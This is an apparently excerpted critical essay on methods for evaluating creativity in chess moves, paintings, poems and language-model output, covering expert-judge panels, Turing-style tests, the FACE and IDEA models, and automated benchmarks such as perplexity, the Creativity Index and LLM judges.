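| Value | Evaluation by the chess program Stockfish | Highest auction price, adjusted for inflation |
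| Surprise | Distance from the average of what earlier players did in the same position | How improbable the image is, given earlier paintings |
| Evidence that it is creative | Experts' comments, which three language models screened | Comments that three language models wrote from web searches |

For chess, this left 639 moves, 78% of them labelled creative. The best version of the formula had an AUC of about 0.64, meaning that, given one creative and one uncreative move, it would rank the creative one higher about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. This is a weak result. Yang and Tuzhilin call it satisfactory, partly because a study that predicted patients' responses to treatment reported 0.60, but the difficulty of a medical prediction is not evidence about chess. The value measure may partly explain the result. Stockfish gives positive numbers when White is ahead and negative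 ones when Black is, and Yang and Tuzhilin write that they used these numbers directly. Unless their code corrects for this, a good move by Black lowers its own value score.

The painting test used 1,862 works by Käthe Kollwitz, Renoir and Picasso. The formula's average error was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. That sounds much better, but the language models had called most of the paintings creative, so the labels may have varied little, and guessing the average every time might have done nearly as well. Yang and Tuzhilin do not report that comparison. They tried three ways of turning the images into numbers, and the simple version of the formula had the same error, 0.0287, with all three. Newness and surprise both depend on those numbers, so these two measures probably contributed very little.

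The choice of value measure matters more for the output view than these scores do. A chess engine estimates who will win, which the rules of chess define, but an auction price is a form of uptake. A painting that has never been to auction has no V, much as an unpublished poem has no standing on the recognition view. Yang and Tuzhilin use the highest price on record because they take it as an estimate of a painting's intrinsic value, and they mention Van Gogh as a case where that value took time to show. This resembles the weak claim about recognition, on which buyers and critics provide evidence of value that already existed. But a maximum can never fall, so a Meissonier painting of Napoleon would keep the value of its highest sale even if hardly anyone now wanted it.

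### Functionalist and ontological creativity

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, distinguish two senses of creativity that arguments about machines tend to confuse. Functionalist creativity depends on whether observers can see that a product is new, valuable and surprising. Ontological creativity also requires the right kind of process, person and social setting. They think nature is creative in the functionalist sense, since it produces shells and landscapes that people find new and beautiful, but not in the ontological sense.

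They wrote in April 2026 about agents, which are systems that run a language model in a loop and let it use tools. They held that agents already had functionalist creativity, except for its highest form. Boden distinguishes combining familiar ideas, exploring what the rules of a style allow, and transforming the rules so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible. Franceschelli and Musolesi credited agents with the first two but not with transformation. They knew that GPT-5.2 had recently derived a new formula in theoretical physics, but they regarded this as extending a pattern. They also held that agents lacked three things that ontological creativity requires:

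- Agents had no interest of their own in a task.
- Their experiences left no lasting trace on the underlying model.
- They did not act intentionally.

The claim about transformation concerns outputs, so new outputs could refute it. AI systems have since proved several famous mathematical conjectures, though a proof can settle an old question without changing the rules of its domain. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that a language model predicts what people would be likely to write and so cannot leave the range of human thought. This is an odd argument for a functionalist to make, because it relies on the model's mechanism, which the functionalist approach was supposed to leave out. They allow an exception for models that later training has pushed away from the human pattern, and they describe such training, which rewards correct or useful answers, as common. They also concede that nobody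 may ever find an effective test for transformational creativity.

More outputs could not refute the other claims in the same way, because those claims are about the maker. An example from the philosopher Berys Gaut illustrates why some people want conditions on the maker. Someone walking through a studio knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and make a beautiful, original picture. The picture passes any test of output, but the visitor made it by accident. Gaut concludes that creativity requires intention.

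In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) instead think that when people call someone creative, they are inferring an ability, an inner organisation that could produce new, valuable and surprising things. Intentions are good evidence of this ability but not the only evidence. On this account, the obvious way to test the visitor is to ask for another picture. A large enough sample of outputs separates ability from luck, which is all that a claim of reliable production needs. This would not satisfy Gaut, who wants to know whether the system is a creative agent, a question the output view cannot answer.

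### The objection from process

In the full paper accompanying his position statement, Colton (2008) describes an imaginary exhibition called "Dots 2008". Two artists show similar paintings of what look like random dots. The first explains that each dot is a friend, whose colour shows how she feels about them and whose position shows how close they are. The second says he mixed random colours and dabbed them on. A visitor decides to buy the first painting, but when he returns a week later he can't tell which it is. He is inconsolable and buys neither. Colton thinks it was perfectly reasonable to prefer one of the paintings, and concludes that people should not assess art, or the software that makes it, by output alone.

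Jordanous asks whether this example is about creativity or only about appeal. People may treasure their grandmother's ring more than an identical one from a shop without thinking it more creative. Similarly, the visitor could want the painting of friends because he finds it touching.

Conceptual art is harder to judge by its output alone. Colton says that the people who admired the urinal Duchamp exhibited were celebrating the artist's creativity, not the value of the object. A judge who looked only at the urinal would find nothing original about it.

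Ritchie's earlier answer was that people who know how someone made a thing can treat the method as an abstract product and compare it with other methods. Duchamp's product was the idea of exhibiting such an object, which was new in 1917. Ritchie compares this to an artist who invents a way of making a sculpture and hires technicians to carry it out. The artist gets the credit for the method, but the technicians may deserve more of the credit for the finished object. Colton accepts this and uses it to explain his own visitor's preference.

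The answer works, but it weakens the output view considerably. If any process can become a product once somebody describes it, the view no longer requires judges to ignore processes, only to specify what they are judging and what they are comparing it with. The answer also implies that the canvas is not always enough, because nobody can see the friends in the dots without being told about them. With software, the method may be the programmer's product rather than the program's, so its originality may show only that the programmer is creative. According to Jordanous, Ritchie had conceded by 2008 that a program's mechanisms can matter in more theoretical research.

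Colton proposes instead that people should call software creative only if they perceive skill, appreciation and imagination in its behavior. By this standard he denied that AARON was creative, because it could not judge which of its pictures were good, and Harold Cohen had to decide each morning which ones to keep. But a researcher can test appreciation through outputs, so at least in this case a requirement about process amounts to a requirement for another kind of output. Ritchie suggests having a program rate its own results and checking whether its ratings agree with those of outside judges. AARON gave no ratings, so it would fail this test too.

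### Fixing the context in advance

The output view leaves out actual recognition and most of the working situation, but it keeps the reference set and the judges. Ritchie acknowledges an "essential reliance on human judgement", and the programs he has in mind aim at "culturally-defined" kinds of thing, such as poems and jokes. A typicality rating depends on what people have previously accepted as a poem. Even the inspiring set is information about how somebody made the program, which no one could get from the results alone.

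A defender can reply that researchers may choose the reference set, the raters and the thresholds before the program runs, so that from then on only the outputs can change the score. The advantages are that nobody can raise the standard after learning that a machine wrote the poems, and that two programs face the same test.

But an evaluation with a fixed context still depends on that context. Statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each year. This makes the years comparable, but the basket still reflects what people were buying when the statisticians chose it. The choice of raters can likewise decide which program wins. Suppose that a rival to the program with ten verses writes ten conventional verses, five of them good. Either group of raters could have been fixed in advance. The first group prefers the original program by six good verses to five, while the second,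 which dislikes experimental verse, prefers the rival by five to four.

How much this matters depends on the domain. Chess players agreed long ago on what counts as winning, so competent judges should mostly agree on a move's value, as they should on whether a mathematical proof is correct. Painting has no such agreement. Colton says that the art world has no collective notion of beauty and that artists would rebel against one if it existed. A fixed standard will therefore be least reliable for works that change people's standards. Raters with the tastes of 1890 would probably have failed Van Gogh and today's raters would pass him, so the result depends on which raters are chosen.

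Once someone has specified a reference set and a kind of judge, a poem can meet that standard before anyone has read or published it. The output view is still right about this, though the strong form of the recognition view denies it. But the claim that a poem is creative is incomplete without the standard, and so is the claim that a program reliably writes creative poems.

Ritchie's ratios for copying and newness have no exact human counterpart, which complicates comparisons between models and people. A company could search its model's training text for copied lines, but nobody can list everything a poet has read or heard. Researchers could instead compare the poet's and the model's work with the same library of earlier poems, but they would then be measuring whether the work is new in history rather than new to its maker.

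## The view that expert judges are a sufficient instrument

Ritchie's criteria require human raters, but the researcher has to find them. The social psychologist Teresa Amabile built a method around the raters instead. When she was a graduate student in the mid-1970s, according to Amabile and Pillemer's *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* (2012), most researchers studied eminent creators or used paper tests to identify creative people. Amabile wanted to know whether circumstances, such as a promised reward, change how creative an ordinary person's work is. Tests designed to bring out differences between people were little use for this, because those differences would hide the effect of the circumstances.

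Amabile published her consensual assessment technique in 1982, and researchers have since used it in hundreds of experiments. The technique rests on an operational definition, one that specifies how to measure creativity. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) defines a product as creative to the extent that "appropriate observers independently agree" that it is. Appropriate observers are people who know the domain. Amabile also accepts a version of the standard definition as an account of what creativity is, but the judges never see that definition.

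This view falls between the recognition view and the output view. Like the recognition view, it measures creativity by people's judgement, but the judges can be ten poets who answered an advertisement and have no control over publication. Like the output view, it allows a poem to be scored before it is published. The technique also needs no theory of how fields work. Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, count its independence from theory as an advantage. Psychologists still disagree about whether creativity is one general ability or many separate ones, but the ratings will be equally usable either way.

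### How a panel works

In Amabile's best-known task, people get cardboard, glue and coloured paper shapes, and have about 15 minutes to make a collage that "makes them feel silly". The rest of the procedure is much the same as for poems or stories.

1. Everyone does the same open-ended task, which should not depend much on special skills.
2. The researcher recruits judges who know the domain, often about ten of them.
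3. The judges work alone, without training or criteria, and use their own sense of what is creative.
4. Each judge sees the works in a different random order. With a shared order, the judges might agree only because they all got tired at the same point.
5. They rate the works relative to one another, not against the masterpieces of the domain.
6. If the task is new, they also rate technical quality and perhaps aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can check that "creative" does not just mean "well made" or "pleasing".
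7. The researcher calculates how well the judges agree and, if they agree well enough, averages their ratings.

The check in step 6 has had encouraging results. In one of Amabile's collage studies, Baer and McKool report, creativity ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with ratings for novel use of materials, but only 0.13 with technical quality and −0.26 with neatness. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship.)

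Because of step 5, a poem may score higher among dull poems than among good ones, so a model's 4.1 in one study is not comparable with a poet's 3.6 in another. To compare them, a researcher has to give both sets of poems to the same judges. The result then applies only to those poets and to the sample of the model's poems that the judges saw.

### What agreement shows

Amabile originally calculated agreement with the Spearman–Brown formula:

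reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' ratings. Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.33 have a reliability of 0.83, which roughly means their average ratings would correlate at 0.83 with those of another ten judges of the same kind. Researchers usually accept a reliability of 0.70 or more.

Reliability rises with the number of judges, so a large panel can pass even if its members barely agree. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) had ten published poets and 106 students rate 205 short science-fiction poems that other college students had written in about ten minutes each. The poets' ratings had a reliability of 0.83 and the students' ratings 0.94, but Kaufman and colleagues calculated that ten students would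 have reached only 0.58. By the formula, that means an average correlation of about 0.12 between two students, so 18 students would be enough to pass the 0.70 threshold.

The students' average ratings correlated at only 0.22 with the poets'. Random error cannot explain this, because both averages were reliable, and correcting for the error raises the figure only to about 0.24. As a group, the students were consistently judging something, but it was mostly not what the poets meant by creativity. Kaufman and colleagues also found that the poets gave lower ratings, and attributed this to the poets' higher standards. That finding is less certain, because one poem has an average student rating of 6.88 on a scale that was supposed to stop at 6.

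Supporters of the technique disagree about whether agreement among judges makes their ratings valid. Hennessey and colleagues write that reliability in this method is equivalent to validity "by definition". If appropriate judges independently agree that something is highly creative, they argue, researchers must accept that it is. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, reply that reliability does not guarantee validity. They suggest that nonexperts might all agree that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium, and they question what that agreement would mean.

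Kaufman and Baer are right. Hennessey and colleagues could say that the 106 students were not appropriate judges, but they would then need some way other than agreement to decide who is appropriate. Their own procedure also goes beyond the definition. They want creativity ratings to be separable from ratings of technical quality because judges might otherwise be rewarding whatever they like. This check would be unnecessary if agreement were validity by definition. Experts can also share a mistake. Ten botanists trained by Lysenko, for example, might have agreed almost perfectly because they had all learned the same false theory.

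### Who is a suitable judge?

For Kaufman and Baer, the ratings are valid because the judges are experts, meaning people "the world has deemed experts" in a domain. Choosing judges this way requires no theory of the field, but it still relies on the field's past decisions about whose judgment counts. The ten poets, for example, qualified because editors had published them.

Experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers want to know who can replace them. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) tested "quasi-experts", who have more experience than novices but no recognised standing. The 41 quasi-experts for short stories were working English teachers, trainee teachers and students of creativity research, and those for mousetrap designs were first-year engineering students. The table shows how closely various groups matched the experts.

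| Works | Experts | Other judges | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 poems | 10 poets | 106 college students | 0.22 |
| 205 short stories | 10 writers | 106 college students | 0.72 |
| 205 short stories | 10 writers | 41 quasi-experts | 0.89 |
| 5 mousetraps | 15 engineers | 31 quasi-experts | 0.52 |
| 22 children's collages | Artists | Psychologists | 0.44 |

Quasi-experts seem to be good substitutes for writers when the works are students' stories. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that they are poor substitutes in engineering, where training is more standardised and the gap between beginners and professionals is wider. This may be true, but the correlation of 0.52 is based on only five mousetraps, so it is compatible with almost any level of agreement.

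More expertise is not always better. Kaufman and Baer describe a study by Hickey in which judges rated music composed by children. Three composers disagreed so much that Hickey could not use their ratings, while music teachers agreed with one another and with music theorists. Two groups of children also agreed with each other, but not with the adults. Although the composers presumably knew the most about composing, the teachers were more familiar with children's compositions.

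Which judges are suitable therefore depends on the works and on the claim being tested. Hennessey and colleagues recommend judges with at least as much expertise as the makers. By that rule, testing a claim that a language model writes as well as published poets requires judges with about as much expertise as those poets, so the crowdworkers who tested Deepspeare could not have settled it. If the claim is only that most readers will enjoy the poems, ordinary readers are the right judges.

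Researchers also run panels in very different ways. In *A Scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) found studies with between 2 and 134 judges and rating scales of three to ten points. In one data set, each judge appears to have made 3,564 ratings. Cseh and Jeffries knew of no study that had tested how many works a judge can compare at once, though step 5 of the procedure depends on it. They also point out that "agreement" can mean ranking the works in the same order or giving them the same scores. If one judge always gives two points more than another, they rank the works identically but disagree about how creative each one is. That disagreement doesn't affect whether the model's poems beat the students', but it does matter when judging whether a poem reaches some fixed level.

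None of this shows that the technique fails, and Cseh and Jeffries want to standardise it rather than abandon it. But readers learn little from being told that a panel of experts rated a work unless the researcher also reports who the experts were, how many works they rated and what they were comparing.

### How a panel differs from a field

A panel of expert judges has a field's knowledge of the domain and, if the judges agree, some of its shared standards, but it lacks most of the field's other features.

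- **Status:** The judges usually don't know who made a work, so a famous name can't help it.
- **Competition for space:** An editor with room for ten poems has to reject the eleventh good one, and may reject a poem because last month's issue had one like it.
- **Stakes:** Editors who choose badly may lose readers or, like those of The Martello Journal, have to apologise. A panel member risks nothing.
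- **Time:** The ten poets had to read 205 poems twice and give each a number. A critic can live with a book for years.
- **Later revision:** A panel reports once, but critics could change their minds about Botticelli.

Leaving status out of the evaluation is mostly an advantage when the question is whether a program's poems are as good as people's. Some competition remains, because Kaufman and colleagues told their judges to spread the poems roughly evenly over the scale, but the poems were compared only with one another.

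A more serious problem is that a panel's verdict can't reflect how experts later revise their opinions. Baer and McKool think this hardly matters for everyday creativity, since few such works are at the cutting edge of a domain. That is a good defence for judging ten-minute poems, but not for judging whether a machine equals the leading artists of its time, because experts have most often changed their minds about work of that kind. Baer and McKool also quote Csikszentmihalyi's requirement that others recognise and adopt a creative idea, but a panel can only recognise it.

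### Turing-style tests

In a Turing-style test, a researcher asks a panel which works a machine made instead of how creative the works are. In Alan Turing's original proposal, an interrogator questions a person and a computer, and the computer counts as intelligent if the interrogator can't tell which is which. Pearce and Wiggins devised a version for music in which people listen to passages by human composers and by a program and try to tell them apart. Boden's version for art is easier to pass, because a program succeeds if people can't distinguish its work from a person's or if they see as much aesthetic value in it.

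Pease and Colton, in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, object that the "or" in Boden's test makes it a different test from Turing's. A picture that people admired but could easily tell was made by a machine would pass Boden's test and fail Turing's. They also object that all these versions leave out the questioning. They would rather have an interrogator ask an art program to draw "something warm", break the rules of Impressionism or explain who influenced its work.

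In 2011 they wrote that no system was anywhere near passing such a test. Chatbots now respond fluently to requests like these, so running one is at least practical. But fluency raises another of their objections, that programmers can win by trickery. AARON's lines had a random wobble that made them look hand-drawn, which may have made people readier to credit the program with artistic insight. Similarly, a chatbot can name plausible influences whether or not they affected the picture.

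Two of their objections are about what the test rewards. People can often tell a child's drawing from an adult's, but nobody thinks the child less creative for that reason. The test would fail a machine for having a recognisable style of its own, but might pass one that produced pastiche, such as a filter that makes photographs look Impressionist. Pearce and Wiggins partly answer this, because their listeners spotted the program's pieces when these were too predictable as well as when they were too strange, so imitation alone was not enough to pass. Their answer works for music within an established style, but not for music that changes the style.

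These objections apply much more to guessing who made a work than to rating it. A panel that only rates creativity can rank a poem first even if a machine obviously wrote it, though judges may still guess who wrote it and let that affect their ratings. Judges' failure to tell two sets of poems apart is also weak evidence that the sets are equal, because the judges may just know little about poetry. Even with good judges, passing the test shows only that the machine's work can be mistaken for that of the particular people in the test.

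### Recording who did what

Pease and Colton's remaining objection is that a blind test removes information people need. They cite a poetry reviewer who would find a certain poem about childbirth mediocre if a mother had written it but insightful if a man had. Charnley, Pease and Colton call such background "framing" in *On the Notion of Framing in Computational Creativity*, and it includes the maker's motives, intentions and methods.

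Pease and Colton offer two models in place of Turing-style tests. The first, FACE, is named for framing, aesthetic, concept and expression. For each of the four, someone can produce either a single item or a method for making them, which gives eight kinds of creative act. Pease and Colton illustrate these with the comics of Gustave Verbeek, whose readers turned the page upside down to read the second half of the story.

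| | A single item | A method |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | An account of the artist's motives | A new way of producing such accounts |
| Aesthetic | The standard that a picture should mean different things from different angles | A way of inventing standards |
| Concept | The idea of a picture that also makes sense upside down | A way of finding other angles, such as a quarter turn |
| Expression | One such drawing | A way of making them, such as drawing a hat that doubles as a mouth |

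A researcher can then record which acts the software performed and which a person performed. If someone asks a language model for a Tang-style poem about autumn, the user supplies the concept and the model supplies the expression. A model that also invented its own standard for good poems would have done more of the creative work. A panel that sees only the poem can't tell who did what, which matters to any claim that the system is a creative agent. In practice, it can be hard to divide the acts between a program and its programmer.

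FACE is less convincing as a scoring method. Pease and Colton suggest, among other measures, counting the creative acts in a given period. But they deliberately set the minimum for a creative act so low that a single new brush stroke counts, so a program that printed random dots quickly enough would easily outscore Verbeek.

### The ideal audience

The second model, IDEA, is about the effect of creative acts on an audience. The name comes from a cycle of iterative development, execution and appreciation. Each member of the audience reports a change in well-being, w, from −1 (worse) to 1 (better), and the effort they spent trying to appreciate the work, c, from 0 to 1. If m is the average of w, the basic measures are:

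- popularity = average of (1 + w) / 2
- disgust = average of (1 − w) / 2
- divisiveness = average of |w − m|
- indifference = 1 − average of |w|
- provocation = average of c

Suppose four people read two poems. The first leaves all four indifferent (0), while the second delights two of them (1) and appals the other two (−1). Both poems average 0, so the average can't distinguish them. IDEA can, because the first poem scores 0 for divisiveness and 1 for indifference, while the second scores 1 and 0. This is an improvement on the consensual technique, which treats disagreement among judges as a fault in the measurement, because an original work may well split its audience.

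Some of the other measures work badly. Disgust is one minus popularity, so the poem that nobody minded scores 0.5 for disgust. Pease and Colton define shock as (1 + disgust − provocation) / 2. If the readers also put no effort into that poem, it would score 0.75 for shock.

The model assumes an ideal audience with ideal information about the background to the work and the development of the software. Colton, Charnley and Pease acknowledge in *Computational Creativity Theory*, their first statement of the two models, that they simplify assumptions about things such as the background material given to software. The model includes some of the social context, such as what the audience knows and how much its members' tastes differ. It leaves out status, competition, stakes and time, so the ideal audience is closer to a well-informed panel than to a field.

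Ideal information also doesn't determine anyone's taste. Parisians in 1890 could have known everything about how Van Gogh worked and still disliked the result. Pease and Colton come close to admitting the problem when they describe how creative software might develop. At the "disruption" stage, some works are so unfamiliar that people can't assess them in current contexts, so somebody has to invent new contexts, which took decades in Van Gogh's case. An audience whose tastes are fixed in advance can't invent those contexts, so for the most original work the ideal audience avoids the social context instead of modelling it. The ideal audience is a reasonable standard to aim at for more ordinary work, although researchers can recruit only real readers and tell them as much as possible.

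## What automated creativity benchmarks measure

The ten poets who tested Amabile's technique had to read 205 poems twice. That process is too slow for a laboratory comparing a new language model with twenty others on hundreds of prompts, so most scores for machine creativity now come from programs.

In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 82 papers and found that conclusions about language models' creativity depend on the evaluation method. Studies that measure distances between meanings report strong creative performance, while those that use expert rubrics report substantial limitations.

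### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists designed the oldest of these tests for people. In J. P. Guilford's alternative uses task, someone lists creative uses for an ordinary object. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, used a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of trousers. Human raters traditionally score how many uses a person lists, and how original, varied and detailed they are. This is slow work, so researchers often leave originality to a program. The program turns the object and the answer into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, arranged so that words with similar meanings point in similar directions. It then calculates

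semantic distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. "Wind chime" should be further from "hammer" than "driving nails" is, which seems right. But "parliament" is probably further still, and nobody can use a hammer as a parliament. Semantic distance covers only the originality half of the standard definition.

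The divergent association task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible, and the score rises with the distances between them. It doesn't measure usefulness. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 9,198 people with 215,542 responses from models, in which the people scored slightly higher on average. It also cites a study in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists. "Ocean" may be far from the other nine words on a list, so it can raise the score every time.

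Singla, Ravichander and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-Creativity*, point out that nobody has yet validated tests such as the alternative uses task for models. Psychologists use this task because they think it indicates a wider ability in people. A model could do well for other reasons, such as having read published answers to the test.

### Scores calculated from the text

Other scores work on any piece of writing. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives the words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each calculated from the words before it, then

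perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model assigns every word in a text a probability of 1/8, the text has a perplexity of 8, as if the model had been choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Random words have a very high perplexity, so perplexity is another measure of novelty but not of value.

The Creativity Index measures how much a text overlaps with text from the web. For a given length L, a program calculates the share of the text's words that are not part of any sequence of L or more words found in a stored collection. It then averages or adds up the shares for several values of L. If a twenty-word poem contains one six-word phrase found on the web, the share is 14/20, or 0.70, for L = 5 and L = 6, and 1 for larger values of L. The same poem therefore averages 0.80 over lengths 5 to 7 but 0.91 over lengths 5 to 11.

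A third approach measures variety in grammar rather than in words. A program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and searches for recurring patterns in the labels. One version compresses the string of labels and divides its original size by its compressed size. Repetitive grammar compresses well, so a higher ratio means less variety.

LLM judges take in a text and a rubric and return a rating. Some benchmarks combine them with other measures. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?*, use a judge for stories, but for questions with correct answers they average three numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 100:

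- usefulness, the share of a model's answers that are correct
- originality, the number of clearly different correct answers
- surprise, 1 minus the average confidence the model states in its correct answers

The last of these is a strange measure of surprise, because it depends on the model's stated confidence in its correct answers, which a reader might find entirely obvious. GPT-4o answered 89.0% of the questions correctly and scored 8.8 for surprise. The smaller GPT-4o-mini answered 73.5% correctly but scored 19.8, because its stated confidence in its correct answers was lower. Its higher surprise score brought the two models' overall creativity scores within two points of each other, at 35.8 and 34.0.

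### Four scores on works already sorted

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), Lu, Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of score on works they had already sorted into creative and uncreative. For writing, they treated 150 stories by people as creative and 150 by language models as uncreative. For problem solving, they compared 573 unconventional ways of using household objects with conventional solutions. For research ideas, they used 513 papers accepted by a major machine-learning conference and 513 it had rejected, grouped so that the two sets had similar scores for soundness and presentation.

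The table gives the creative set's result first in each pair. A good measure would show a higher number for the creative set in every row except grammatical patterns, where it should be lower.

| Score | Stories | Household problems | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a common grammatical pattern | 77% / 97% | 39% / 32% | 55% / 63% |
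| LLM judge's rating | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

The Creativity Index separated the stories but not the solutions or the papers, presumably because an original idea can be expressed in ordinary phrases. Even for the stories, the result depended on the range of word-sequence lengths. With one collection of web text, the gap was 0.18 when Lu and colleagues used only sequences of at least five words, and 0.05 when they averaged over lengths 5 to 11.

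Perplexity did not separate creative from uncreative work in any of the tests. It was slightly higher for the uncreative stories and solutions, and all the differences were tiny compared with the variation within each set. Grammatical patterns distinguished creative from uncreative stories well, as the models kept writing that someone's life "takes a turn when" something happens. On household problems, though, the patterns were more common in the unconventional solutions.

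The LLM judge is less reliable than its averages suggest. Lu and colleagues tried several models as judges and reported results for the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they required a story to score at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality to count as creative, only 3 of the 150 human stories passed, and none of the models' did. Accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. A similar test on the papers gave 54%. Changing "conventional" to "unconventional" in the question produced contradictory verdicts on about a fifth of the solutions. Newer models may be more consistent judges, but they would need to be tested in the same way.

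The sorting also has problems. Treating human stories as creative and machine stories as uncreative assumes the answer to a question that many people want a benchmark to settle. A program that only detected machine writing would get a perfect score, so the Creativity Index's one success is weak evidence that it measures creativity. The research papers are a better test because a real field decided which ones to accept, though reviewers make mistakes and a paper can be worth accepting without being very original. None of the four scores came close to predicting the conference's decisions.

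Close readings by experts confirm that counting unfamiliar phrases is a weak way to measure creativity. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, collected 8,618 annotations from expert writers. The writers were somewhat more likely to judge a phrase creative if its word sequence was rarer, but they judged about 91% of the rarest quarter of phrases not to be creative.

### Comparing scores with readers' ratings

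Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, avoided the sorting problem by asking readers to rate stories. They used 100 human-written stories from an online writing forum and 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 115 readers rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing which were written by people.

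The readers rated the machine stories 3.27 for creativity on average and the human stories 3.16, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The Creativity Index correlated at only 0.07 with the readers' creativity ratings. The strongest positive correlation for any of the calculated scores was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and how elaborate a story seemed.

These correlations would be low even for a good measure, because each story had only about 2.2 ratings. If the readers agreed as little as the 106 students who rated poems for Kaufman and colleagues, their average ratings would have a reliability of about 0.23 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Even a perfect measure of the readers' shared judgment would correlate with those averages at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. A correlation of 0.07 is still poor, but it is weaker evidence against the measure than it would be with ten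 readers per story.

Tutone and colleagues also used an LLM judge, Llama 3.3. It gave all 100 machine stories 5 out of 5 for creativity, so its scores did not distinguish the best from the worst. The researchers describe this as a preference for machine writing in general, since none of the five models that wrote the stories was a Llama model. The evidence for this preference is clearest in the novelty ratings, where the judge rated the machine stories 0.70 points higher than the human stories and the readers rated them 0.15 points higher. For overall creativity, the judge's gap of 0.10 was about the same as the readers' 0.11, but it could not have been much larger because the human stories already averaged 4.90.

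### Quality on unusual prompts

Wang and colleagues propose that creativity benchmarks all test performance in the "long tail". They imagine a distribution showing how common each combination of prompt and answer is in some body of text. Ordinary requests with ordinary answers are at its peak, and rare combinations are in its tail. Like Yang and Tuzhilin, they multiply novelty by quality, so a difference in quality matters more when novelty is high.

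Nobody can calculate the whole distribution, so they use a shortcut.

1. For each prompt in a benchmark, a program finds the share of four-word sequences that never appear in the Pile, a large collection of text for training models.
2. It does the same for the answers of 26 models and averages the results.
3. It combines the two numbers by taking their geometric mean, and ranks the prompts from most to least novel.
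4. The score, called q@Tail(α), is a model's average quality on the most novel share α of the prompts, such as the top quarter.

For writing, the quality score comes from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics and factual questions, the score usually measures whether the answer is correct.

To see whether this has anything to do with creativity, they compared rankings of models with the creative-writing ranking on LM Arena, a public website where users vote for the better of two answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

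τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The prompts of one creative-writing benchmark were divided into five groups, from least to most novel. In the three least novel groups, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.06 to 0.15, meaning that 53% to 58% of the pairs were in the same order in both. In the two most novel groups, τ was 0.39 and 0.33, meaning that about 70% and 67% of the pairs were in the same order.

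That improvement is real, but its meaning is uncertain. Unusual prompts may just be better at revealing which models are more capable. The same pattern appeared on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with correct answers, and LM Arena's creative-writing ranking has a correlation of 0.94 with its overall ranking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate creativity from general capability. The pattern also did not hold on two other story-writing benchmarks, where agreement was slightly lower in the most novel group than in the least novel one.

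q@Tail is also limited as a measure of creativity because it uses the same novelty ranking of prompts for every model, whatever the model writes. A model could answer strange prompts with polished clichés and still score highly. The score is best treated as evidence that a system reliably writes well when the request is unusual.

### What the scores keep of the context

None of these scores includes uptake. LM Arena's votes are closer to a blind panel's ratings than to uptake, because a user can prefer an answer without using it. The table shows how the scores treat the other three meanings of context.

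| Score | Comparison works | Judges | Working situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent-thinking tests with semantic distance | Left out, since the program compares an answer only with the prompt or with itself | Left out | Fixed by standard instructions, sometimes with a time limit |
| Perplexity | Approximated by the scoring model's training text | Left out | Left out |
| Creativity Index | Fixed as a stored collection of web text | Left out | Left out |
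| Grammatical patterns | Fixed as the text itself or the other texts in the test | Left out | Left out |
| LLM judge | Approximated by whatever the judge learned in training | Approximated by the judge and its rubric | Left out, unless the prompt describes it |
| Long-tail score | Fixed as the Pile | Approximated by a reward model, or replaced by correct answers | Fixed as a prompt and a model's settings |

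The collections in the table are mostly convenient substitutes for Ritchie's inspiring set, and a model may have learned from text they do not contain. They also leave out what the same model has told other users, which matters more for a chatbot than for a poet.

### One original answer, given to thousands

A simple measure of originality is 1 minus the share of a comparison group that gave the same answer. Suppose that one person in a hundred, asked for a metaphor about time, compares it to a pickpocket, but a chatbot gives this answer to 40 users in a hundred. The metaphor scores 0.99 when compared with people's answers and 0.60 when compared with the chatbot's other answers. Both scores are correct, but a judge who sees only one metaphor cannot know how often the chatbot repeats it.

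Repetition across responses matters most for the claim that a system reliably produces creative work, because a model that gives 400 people the same excellent metaphor has not produced 400 creative ideas.

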